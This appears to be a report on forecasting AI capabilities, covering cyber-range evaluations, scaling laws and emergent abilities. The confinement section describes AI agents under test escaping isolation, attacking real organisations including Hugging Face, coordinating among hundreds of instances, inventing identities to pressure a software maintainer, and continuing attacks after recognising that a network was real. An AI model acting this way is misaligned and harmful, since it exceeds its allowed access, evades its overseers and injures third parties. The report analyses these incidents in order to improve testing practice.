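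AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access. AISI noted that the test range has no active defenders, little of the defensive software that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

To estimate how much the missing alarms could matter, suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that finishes 30% of undefended attacks would then finish about 6% of defended ones. It would finish about 22% if the chance of detection at each step were 1%, and about 1% if it were 10%.

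The range doesn't show which of these detection rates is realistic. The model might also act more quietly if noise were penalized, since the test gave it no reason to. Even a 6% chance of success might be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they rob. Fifty attacks on different companies at that rate would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Confinement rests on a forecast

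Before a test starts, the tester has to decide how strongly to confine the model. That decision depends on what the model can break out of, which is part of what a hacking test is meant to measure. In 2026, three organisations made this decision so badly that AI agents under test attacked real systems. Each organisation made a different mistake, with different lessons for forecasting.

Anthropic's case resulted mainly from faulty set-up. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, and they used basic techniques.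 In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. In September, it reported that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Somebody could have prevented this by checking whether the connection was closed, without a better forecast of the models' abilities. But a correct set-up would also have hidden something Anthropic did not know about its models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, largely because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. When researchers re-ran parts of the record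 with clearer signs that the network was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it called the margin narrow in several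 cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and advice online that later agents found and used.

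The internet connection worked as AISI intended. But AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it had forecast that the next models would use the connection as the previous ones had.

OpenAI had the strongest confinement of the three and the largest incident. In July it was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated and had tested the isolation beforehand. The agents still reached the internet through previously unknown flaws they found in software the environment relied on. From there, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

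Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

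METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The figures are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read a huge number of very long transcripts and had incomplete data on the agents' activity.

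OpenAI seems to have underestimated the agents' capability, since it had checked the isolation and they got past it anyway. But the company also had evidence that its estimate was wrong. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as describing several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service, closing the gaps it knew about and assuming that the agents would not find new ones. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the same day that OpenAI finished rebuilding.

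Faulty tasks contributed as well. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that some of these were impossible. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. An agent has more reason to look for an illegitimate solution when no legitimate one is available, as AISI also found.

The difference between these causes matters for forecasting because they need different remedies. A tester can find an open connection by checking for it. But checking for known weaknesses does not protect against an agent that can discover new ones, so the tester must either predict that ability or build confinement that would hold against a model much stronger than expected. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests would apply here too, since one of those assumptions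 is that the model cannot get out.

### What the incidents revealed about real targets

The incidents also provided some of the evidence that closed tests leave out. OpenAI argued, based on the attack on Hugging Face, that the hacking abilities AISI had measured in its ranges also apply in the real world.

OpenAI's agents got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a real company with its own security staff, which "The Last Ones" could not have shown to be possible. But the attack is only loosely comparable to that test. AISI tested agents one at a time, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One successful attack is also not enough to estimate a success rate, and Hugging Face's defenders did detect and stop it.

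The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July suggest that some real targets are no harder to attack than the simulated ones. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Because a range has no defenders, it is easier to attack than a well-run company's network, but perhaps not much easier than a badly run one.

### How testing changed, and what it costs

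Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of internet access. By the end of August it had resumed them under new rules, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that each challenge has a solution, tell the model which systems it may attack, and use a monitor that can end a run as soon as the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same practices.

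One of the new rules is that before an evaluation, testers should ask the model itself to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second layer of confinement. This replaces some of the guesswork in forecasting with measurement, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't escape. A supervised trial of one agent might have found the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, but it would have been less likely to show what hundreds of agents could do by sharing discoveries over several days.

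AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls and live monitoring into its ranges. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI acknowledged that the response had caused significant cost and delay to its research.

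In a post on 13 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that web-search tests that still needed a connection now had real-time monitoring.

Testing a model without internet access is a reasonable precaution, but a hacking test run this way may understate how much the model could help a criminal who has that access. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from older tests that allowed internet access. If a new model scores no higher than its predecessor did with internet access, the new model may still be more capable. Testers could correct for this by re-running older models under the new rules, at some expense.

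Live monitoring also limits what testers can learn. If a run ends at the first forbidden action, they learn that the model was willing to take it, but not how far it would have gone or whether it would have stopped by itself. Telling a model clearly what it may attack makes the test safer, but testers then learn less about what it would do without such instructions.

Testers can recover some of this information by making the simulation more realistic. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. These would help replace the invented detection rates above with measured ones, though the measured rates would still depend on how closely the simulated defenders resembled real ones.

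To recreate its own incidents safely, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems. Like the original, the simulation had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring from these results what the models would do on a real network.

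## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

The tests described so far all require a finished model. A developer that wants to predict a model's abilities before paying to train it has to rely on results from other models. The best-controlled way to do this is to train much smaller models by the same method.

### Fitting and extending a curve

The developer first fixes a recipe: the design of the network, the mix of training text, the training algorithm and, usually, the amount of text per unit of model size. It trains a series of small models by that recipe, each with more compute than the last, and measures each model's loss on text kept out of the training data. It then fits a formula, called a scaling law, to these results and uses it to predict the planned model's loss from its compute. A careful developer leaves the largest of the small models out of the fit and checks whether the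 formula predicts its loss correctly.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts. A standard language model takes about 6*ND* operations to train, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula for loss as

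L(C) = aC^b + c

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and the developer finds *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. If *b* is −0.15, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by about 0.71, and four tenfold increases cut it to a quarter.

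### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI used this formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the curve to models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. OpenAI reports that the final loss matched the prediction closely.

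OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of exercises in writing short Python functions. A model's pass rate on an exercise is the fraction of its attempts that work. For this, OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of exercises. It is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. The constants α and *k* are positive, so the average falls towards zero as compute grows.

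Suppose a small model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute has an average of 3.0, or a typical pass rate of about 5%. If *k* is 0.15, the thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the average by 1,000^(−0.15), or about 0.355. The predicted average for the full model is then about 1.06, a typical pass rate of 35%. If *k* is 0.12, the predicted average is about 1.31, a typical pass rate of 27%.

The developer has to estimate *k* from the small models, where values of 0.15 and 0.12 are hard to tell apart. At 1/10,000 of the planned compute, the typical pass rate would be about 1.4% if *k* were 0.15 and 1.9% if it were 0.12. Distinguishing between these rates takes thousands of attempts, and choosing the wrong *k* would change the final forecast by eight percentage points.

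The "typical" pass rate in this example is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever exercises differ in difficulty. If a model passes one exercise 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average score is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. This formula therefore does not forecast the benchmark's headline score.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest exercises and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. OpenAI reported that its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that the others were almost as good. The exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI showed the fit on graphs but gave no numerical error.

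The inaccurate prediction for the easiest group is a little surprising, because small models succeed most often there and their pass rates are the easiest to measure. OpenAI did not explain the error, but noted that performance on an individual exercise sometimes gets worse with scale, so the smooth curve describes the group as a whole and not each exercise in it.

A more serious restriction is that OpenAI used only exercises that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and measuring a very low rate takes many attempts. OpenAI suspected that the formula held for every exercise in the set, but it could not check this for the ones that small models never solved, which are the most like a dangerous capability that current models lack.

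### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a forecaster with no access to OpenAI's data also published a prediction of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. He estimated GPT-4's training compute, used published scaling laws to turn that into a loss, and drew a straight line through earlier models' losses and MMLU scores. He predicted 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the previous record was 75.2%.

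The forecaster predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4%, and it scored 86.4%. He called this fairly accurate because his prediction was about 8% below the actual score. A critic replied that he should have compared the error rates. He had predicted 20.6% wrong answers and GPT-4 gave 13.6%, so he had expected about one and a half times as many mistakes as it made. The critic's measure is better near the top of a scale, where a few points can separate a system that people must check constantly from one they can mostly leave alone.

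His compute estimate may have caused part of the error. He had assumed about 5.6 × 10^24 operations, and Epoch AI later estimated about 2.2 × 10^25, nearly four times as much. OpenAI knew how much compute it would use, but anyone forecasting a competitor's model has to guess.

### How small the small models can be

Forecasting from smaller models takes less compute, so researchers have tried to find the smallest model size at which scaling laws hold. Earlier surveys had concluded that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this was only because researchers had not tuned those models well enough.

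Before training, a developer must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

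Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, a developer has about a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smallest models will often perform worse than they could with better settings, which tends to make the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too favourable.

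Developers can tune small models thoroughly because each training run takes little compute. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

But even with well-tuned small models, Lourie and colleagues found that their scaling laws held up over only about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size gave very different predictions, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed.

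This happens, for example, with two invented curves, L = 2.0C^(−0.15) + 1.5 and L = 1.7C^(−0.192) + 1.8, where *C* is measured in multiples of the smallest run. For *C* between 1 and 100, they never differ by more than 0.03, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. At *C* = 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times the largest run, the first curve gives a loss of 1.75 and the second 1.92.

The same problem affected a real comparison in the paper, of two positions for a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals within a steady range. When the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the extended curves eventually crossed, putting the design that had done worse at every tested size ahead. The curves never crossed when the researchers assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs.

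OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4 extrapolated much further, but its small models may have been small only compared with GPT-4. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, 1/10,000 of it is about 2 × 10^21 operations. Training a model with 4 million parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about a millionth of that.

### When the training text runs out

A scaling law also assumes that the large model will be trained on the same kind of text as the small ones. This is becoming harder to ensure because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. Developers can train on the same text several times or have another model paraphrase it, but a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one.

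Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much less. They started from a common version of the loss law that separates model size from data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then replaced *D* with *D* + η*D*′, where *D*′ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text and η is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. They fitted η on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The benefit of extra text levelled off at a ceiling, R\*, measured as a multiple of the original text. If *r* is the amount of extra text, measured the same way, its total value is R\*(1 − e^(−r/R\*)).

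For example, training on the same text four times (*r* = 3) is worth about 3.1 passes over fresh text if the ceiling is 4, and about 2.6 if it is 2. Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling falls as models get larger and as the amount of fresh text per parameter grows. A developer that trained its small models only on fresh text, but has to repeat some text for its large model, would therefore predict too low a loss. A developer that repeated text at every size could still make a wrong prediction if it assumed that repetition helps a large model as much as a small one.

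### From compute to a test score

Researchers have tried several ways to predict a large model's score on a particular test from its compute. In one method, the developer predicts the model's loss from its compute, then uses a second curve, fitted to smaller models, to convert that loss into a score. There is some reason to expect this to work, because models that reach the same loss on the same training data tend to have similar abilities, even when they differ in size. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, first predicting how much probability a model would assign to the right answer and then how often it would choose that answer.

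The disadvantage is that errors accumulate. Suppose a score rises by three points for every 0.01 drop in loss. If the loss forecast is off by 0.02, the score forecast will be off by six points, before counting any error in the second curve.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate step. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula

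−log Q = A/C^α

where *Q* is the accuracy on a benchmark. This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for coding exercises, but it takes the logarithm of the average score where OpenAI averaged the logarithms. As a result, it predicts the headline score and can include questions that no small model answers correctly. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero.

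Curves fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Using the same data, they separately compared the direct method with two versions of the method that goes through loss, and with a more flexible direct curve that has a bend in it.

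| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.96% | 1.5 |
| Direct, curve with a bend | 2.71% | 2.0 |
| Through loss, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 |
| Through loss, S-shaped curve | 6.35% | 4.7 |

The bent curve fit the small models better than the simple power law did, but its predictions for the large models were slightly worse. A close fit to the small models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

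A 6.7-fold increase in compute is also small. In the invented coding example above, the two values of *k* led to forecasts eight points apart after a thousandfold increase. After a 6.7-fold increase, the forecasts would be 10.5% and 9.2%, only 1.3 points apart. Krajewski and colleagues have shown that a good recipe gives accurate forecasts for the next modest step, but not that the same curve would hold over an increase as large as OpenAI's. A developer that takes several modest steps can correct the curve after each one.

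Their method also works only if the small models already have some of the ability. They excluded from the fit any model that scored less than five points above random guessing, because such scores were too noisy. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance, although the curves for general questions still fitted well. So a forecast made for one mix of training text can't be applied to another.

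### Using many public models at once

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 existing base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes built with the same recipe.

Model families get different scores from the same compute, so one curve of score against compute won't fit them all. But models that scored higher on one of eight standard benchmarks tended to score higher on the others. A single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three measures for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

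Ruan and colleagues therefore forecast in two steps. The first predicts these measures of ability from compute, using a separate line for each model family. The second predicts performance on a harder task from ability, using one curve for all families. Two models with the same ability get the same predicted score on the harder task, even if one used ten times as much compute.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports that GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Placing GPT-4 on that curve required its scores on simpler benchmarks, which nobody could have had before GPT-4 existed. The method therefore predicts results on hard tests from results on easier ones, which is useful when the hard tests are slow or dangerous to run. To predict a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster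 would also need to know how capability grows with training compute in that model's family, and a new training recipe has no earlier models from which to estimate this.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a much larger collection of about 7,000 post-trained models to estimate how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models. At 10^24 operations, for example, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

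The method was tested by fitting the curve to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the curve too often in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions.

If 96% of models fall below the curve instead of the intended 98%, the error is only two points, but twice as many models exceed the curve as the forecaster intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed its intended share by 2.2 points, only somewhat better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they tested whether the curve stays valid over time, but not whether it can predict models larger than any in the data.

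### Measuring progress before the model succeeds

Methods that start from scores have trouble when every small model scores near zero. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to avoid this problem by showing a model an expert's written solution and measuring how well the model predicts each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the important steps in a solution. The researchers computed 80 such measures, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices, with extra weight on rare tokens or on points where the model was uncertain.

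One test of the method used snapshots of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. The method used snapshots from the first 80,000 training steps to predict the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

These averages combine results that varied a good deal between benchmarks. The new measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, they were wrong by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the loss forecast. But on the easier version of a science exam, they were wrong by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss forecast.

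These results come from one model at different stages of training, so they do not show that testing small models can predict how a large one will perform. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not forecast accuracy on the hardest reasoning tests. The method also needs good written solutions, which nobody can supply for attacks that humans have not yet invented.

### How often scores follow a smooth curve

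The accurate forecasts above mostly come from benchmarks where scores change predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from an earlier project that had trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed steeply.

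Small changes to the experiment could change the result. Two projects tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but the number of answer choices and other details differed. In one project the scores rose and fell irregularly with scale, while in the other they followed a clean curve. Even the text used to measure loss mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one set of training data seemed to give better results than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

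The 39% figure comes from one project and from tasks that its designers had not chosen for predictability, so it is not an estimate for tests in general. Some of the irregularity comes from poor measurement. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models were too similar in loss. It showed a clear trend in the other project, which covered a wider range. For another task, a version of the software used in one project listed wrong answers as correct. Lourie and colleagues accept that better technique may overcome many of the failures they found.

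Krajewski and colleagues present their results on twelve benchmarks as a reply to this pessimism, and the two sets of results are compatible. Krajewski's team used one carefully tuned recipe, left out models that scored near chance and extrapolated a short way. They also warn that scores on tests combining very different tasks can still be irregular. The earlier project that supplied the 46 tasks had found that average error across many tasks fell smoothly as loss improved, although error fell less smoothly on most of the individual tasks.

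A developer deciding whether a larger model is worth the money can rely on a forecast of its average score over many tasks, but safety can depend on a single dangerous skill. To forecast that skill, the developer first has to show that scores on tests of it follow a curve across smaller models, but scores don't always do so. OpenAI gave the example of a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

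### What pre-training compute leaves out

Post-training now raises scores more than it did for GPT-4, and a forecast based only on pre-training compute omits this gain. Zhang and colleagues show that the size of the gain depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, base models already scored close to the best post-trained models, but they scored far below them in mathematics and instruction following.

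From 2022 to 2026, the period the data covers, the fitted upper limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better base models and more training text contributed to both gains, and some developers may have trained on problems like those in the tests. Still, a forecaster who had used the early models to predict how well later models of this size could do in mathematics would have greatly underestimated them.

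Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. A formula that predicted capability from training compute alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses when it runs, so forecasters have to specify the compute allowed during the test as well as the compute used in training.

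Some researchers have tried to include these factors in the formula. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to predict the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a programming exercise succeeds:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The last term allows the benefit of extra attempts to change with training compute. In their data, larger models gained more from each increase in the number of attempts. Their predictions for more compute and more attempts than they had used in the fit were off by an average of 2.8 points. But independent attempts are easier to model than a long chain of reasoning or an agent that learns from its mistakes, and their models had no post-training.

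Ruan and colleagues report that they could use weak models to predict how much stronger models would benefit from reasoning step by step, or from answering several times and choosing the most common answer. Patel and colleagues found that some of their measures also changed smoothly during post-training. They could extend the curve to predict results at nearly twice the amount of training they had used to fit it, with an average error of about 4% of the measure's total range.

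Post-training can be predictable if a developer keeps its methods fixed, because the developer can then study it at small scale, as with pre-training. But these methods have been changing quickly, and a developer can apply a new one to a finished model within weeks, without the long and expensive pre-training run that would otherwise give warning of a large change.

### Publishing predictions in advance

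Most of the forecasts in this section were tested on models that already existed. Researchers hid some of the results, fitted a curve to the rest and checked it against the hidden results. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but people who have all the data can choose, even unintentionally, a formula that happens to fit it. Patel's team guarded against this by using only early snapshots to choose among its 80 measures. A forecaster who registers a prediction before the large model exists can't choose a formula to suit that model's results.

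In its 2023 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Twenty months later, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no record of successful forecasts existed. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in 2024 and promised to report how well the formulas predicted later models.

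A useful registered prediction would specify the test, its rules and budget, and the expected score with a range of error. The GPT-4 predictions included only some of these details. OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret and showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could see that the points lay near the curve but could not repeat the calculation. A company could keep these figures secret and still publish the expected score before training ends, which would let outsiders judge whether its forecasts come true.

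## Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers can forecast a larger model's performance from small models only if the small models already succeed at least occasionally. If every small model scores zero on a test, or no better than guessing, there is no trend to extrapolate. The results are equally consistent with the next model passing or failing.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10^22 operations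 did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Experts had already misread flat results. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later scored above chance without those changes by training PaLM with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

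Techniques for improving a model can also start to work suddenly. Asking LaMDA to reason step by step did not beat ordinary prompting until training compute reached about 10^23 operations. In another experiment, training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A developer that tests elicitation techniques on small models could therefore discard one that would work well on a large model.

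The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because it is smaller than the first model known to have a dangerous ability.

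### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers scored the tests had produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and errors are independent, then

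accuracy ≈ p^L.

The same calculation applies to a task with 20 steps that must all succeed.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose five successive models get each step of a 20-step task right 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 98% of the time. Their skill improves steadily, but a tester who records only completed tasks sees success rates near zero for the first three models, then 12% for the fourth and 67% for the fifth.

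A small test can hide the early progress. On 100 problems, the model with 70% accuracy per step has a 92% chance of scoring zero, and the model with 80% has a 31% chance. The tester would need thousands of problems to see that the second model is about 14 times as likely as the first to complete a task.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped at the largest sizes when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but improved steadily with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest models gave completely correct answers more often than chance.

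"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, the collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claimed jumps came. More than 92% of the claims relied on two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. If most of the tests used those two rules anyway, most jumps would appear under them regardless of whether the rules caused the jumps. As a more direct check, the paper rescored the same LaMDA results with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

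Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that scoring explained some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models have none. Wei's team had made a weaker version of the point in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

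### Harm can depend on the whole task

If a skill grows smoothly, a tester may be able to track it by scoring individual steps. The UK AI Security Institute does something similar when it reports the average number of steps completed in "The Last Ones".

But what matters to the victim of an attack is whether the whole task succeeds. A thief who completes 19 steps out of 20 but fails to copy the data has stolen nothing. When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of a successful theft rises from about one in eight to two in three. A gradual gain in skill can therefore cause a sudden increase in danger. The argument about scoring gives developers reason to hope they can predict such a jump, but not to think it is harmless.

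Converting accuracy per step into success on the whole task is also harder than the formula suggests. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 19 steps of a 20-step task and 5% of the time on the remaining one. Its average accuracy is 94.3%, and if every step had that accuracy, it would finish the task 31% of the time. It actually finishes 4% of the time. If a training method raises the difficult step to 90%, the model finishes 74% of the time, while its average accuracy rises by only about four points. A tester therefore needs to know which step is limiting the model. Real agents can also notice a mistake and try again, which the formula ignores.

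### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Later work found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

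A jump can also have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network can't solve, however much training it gets, unless it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. This is a strong counterexample to the view that all jumps come from scoring, but it doesn't show how often real abilities have such a minimum.

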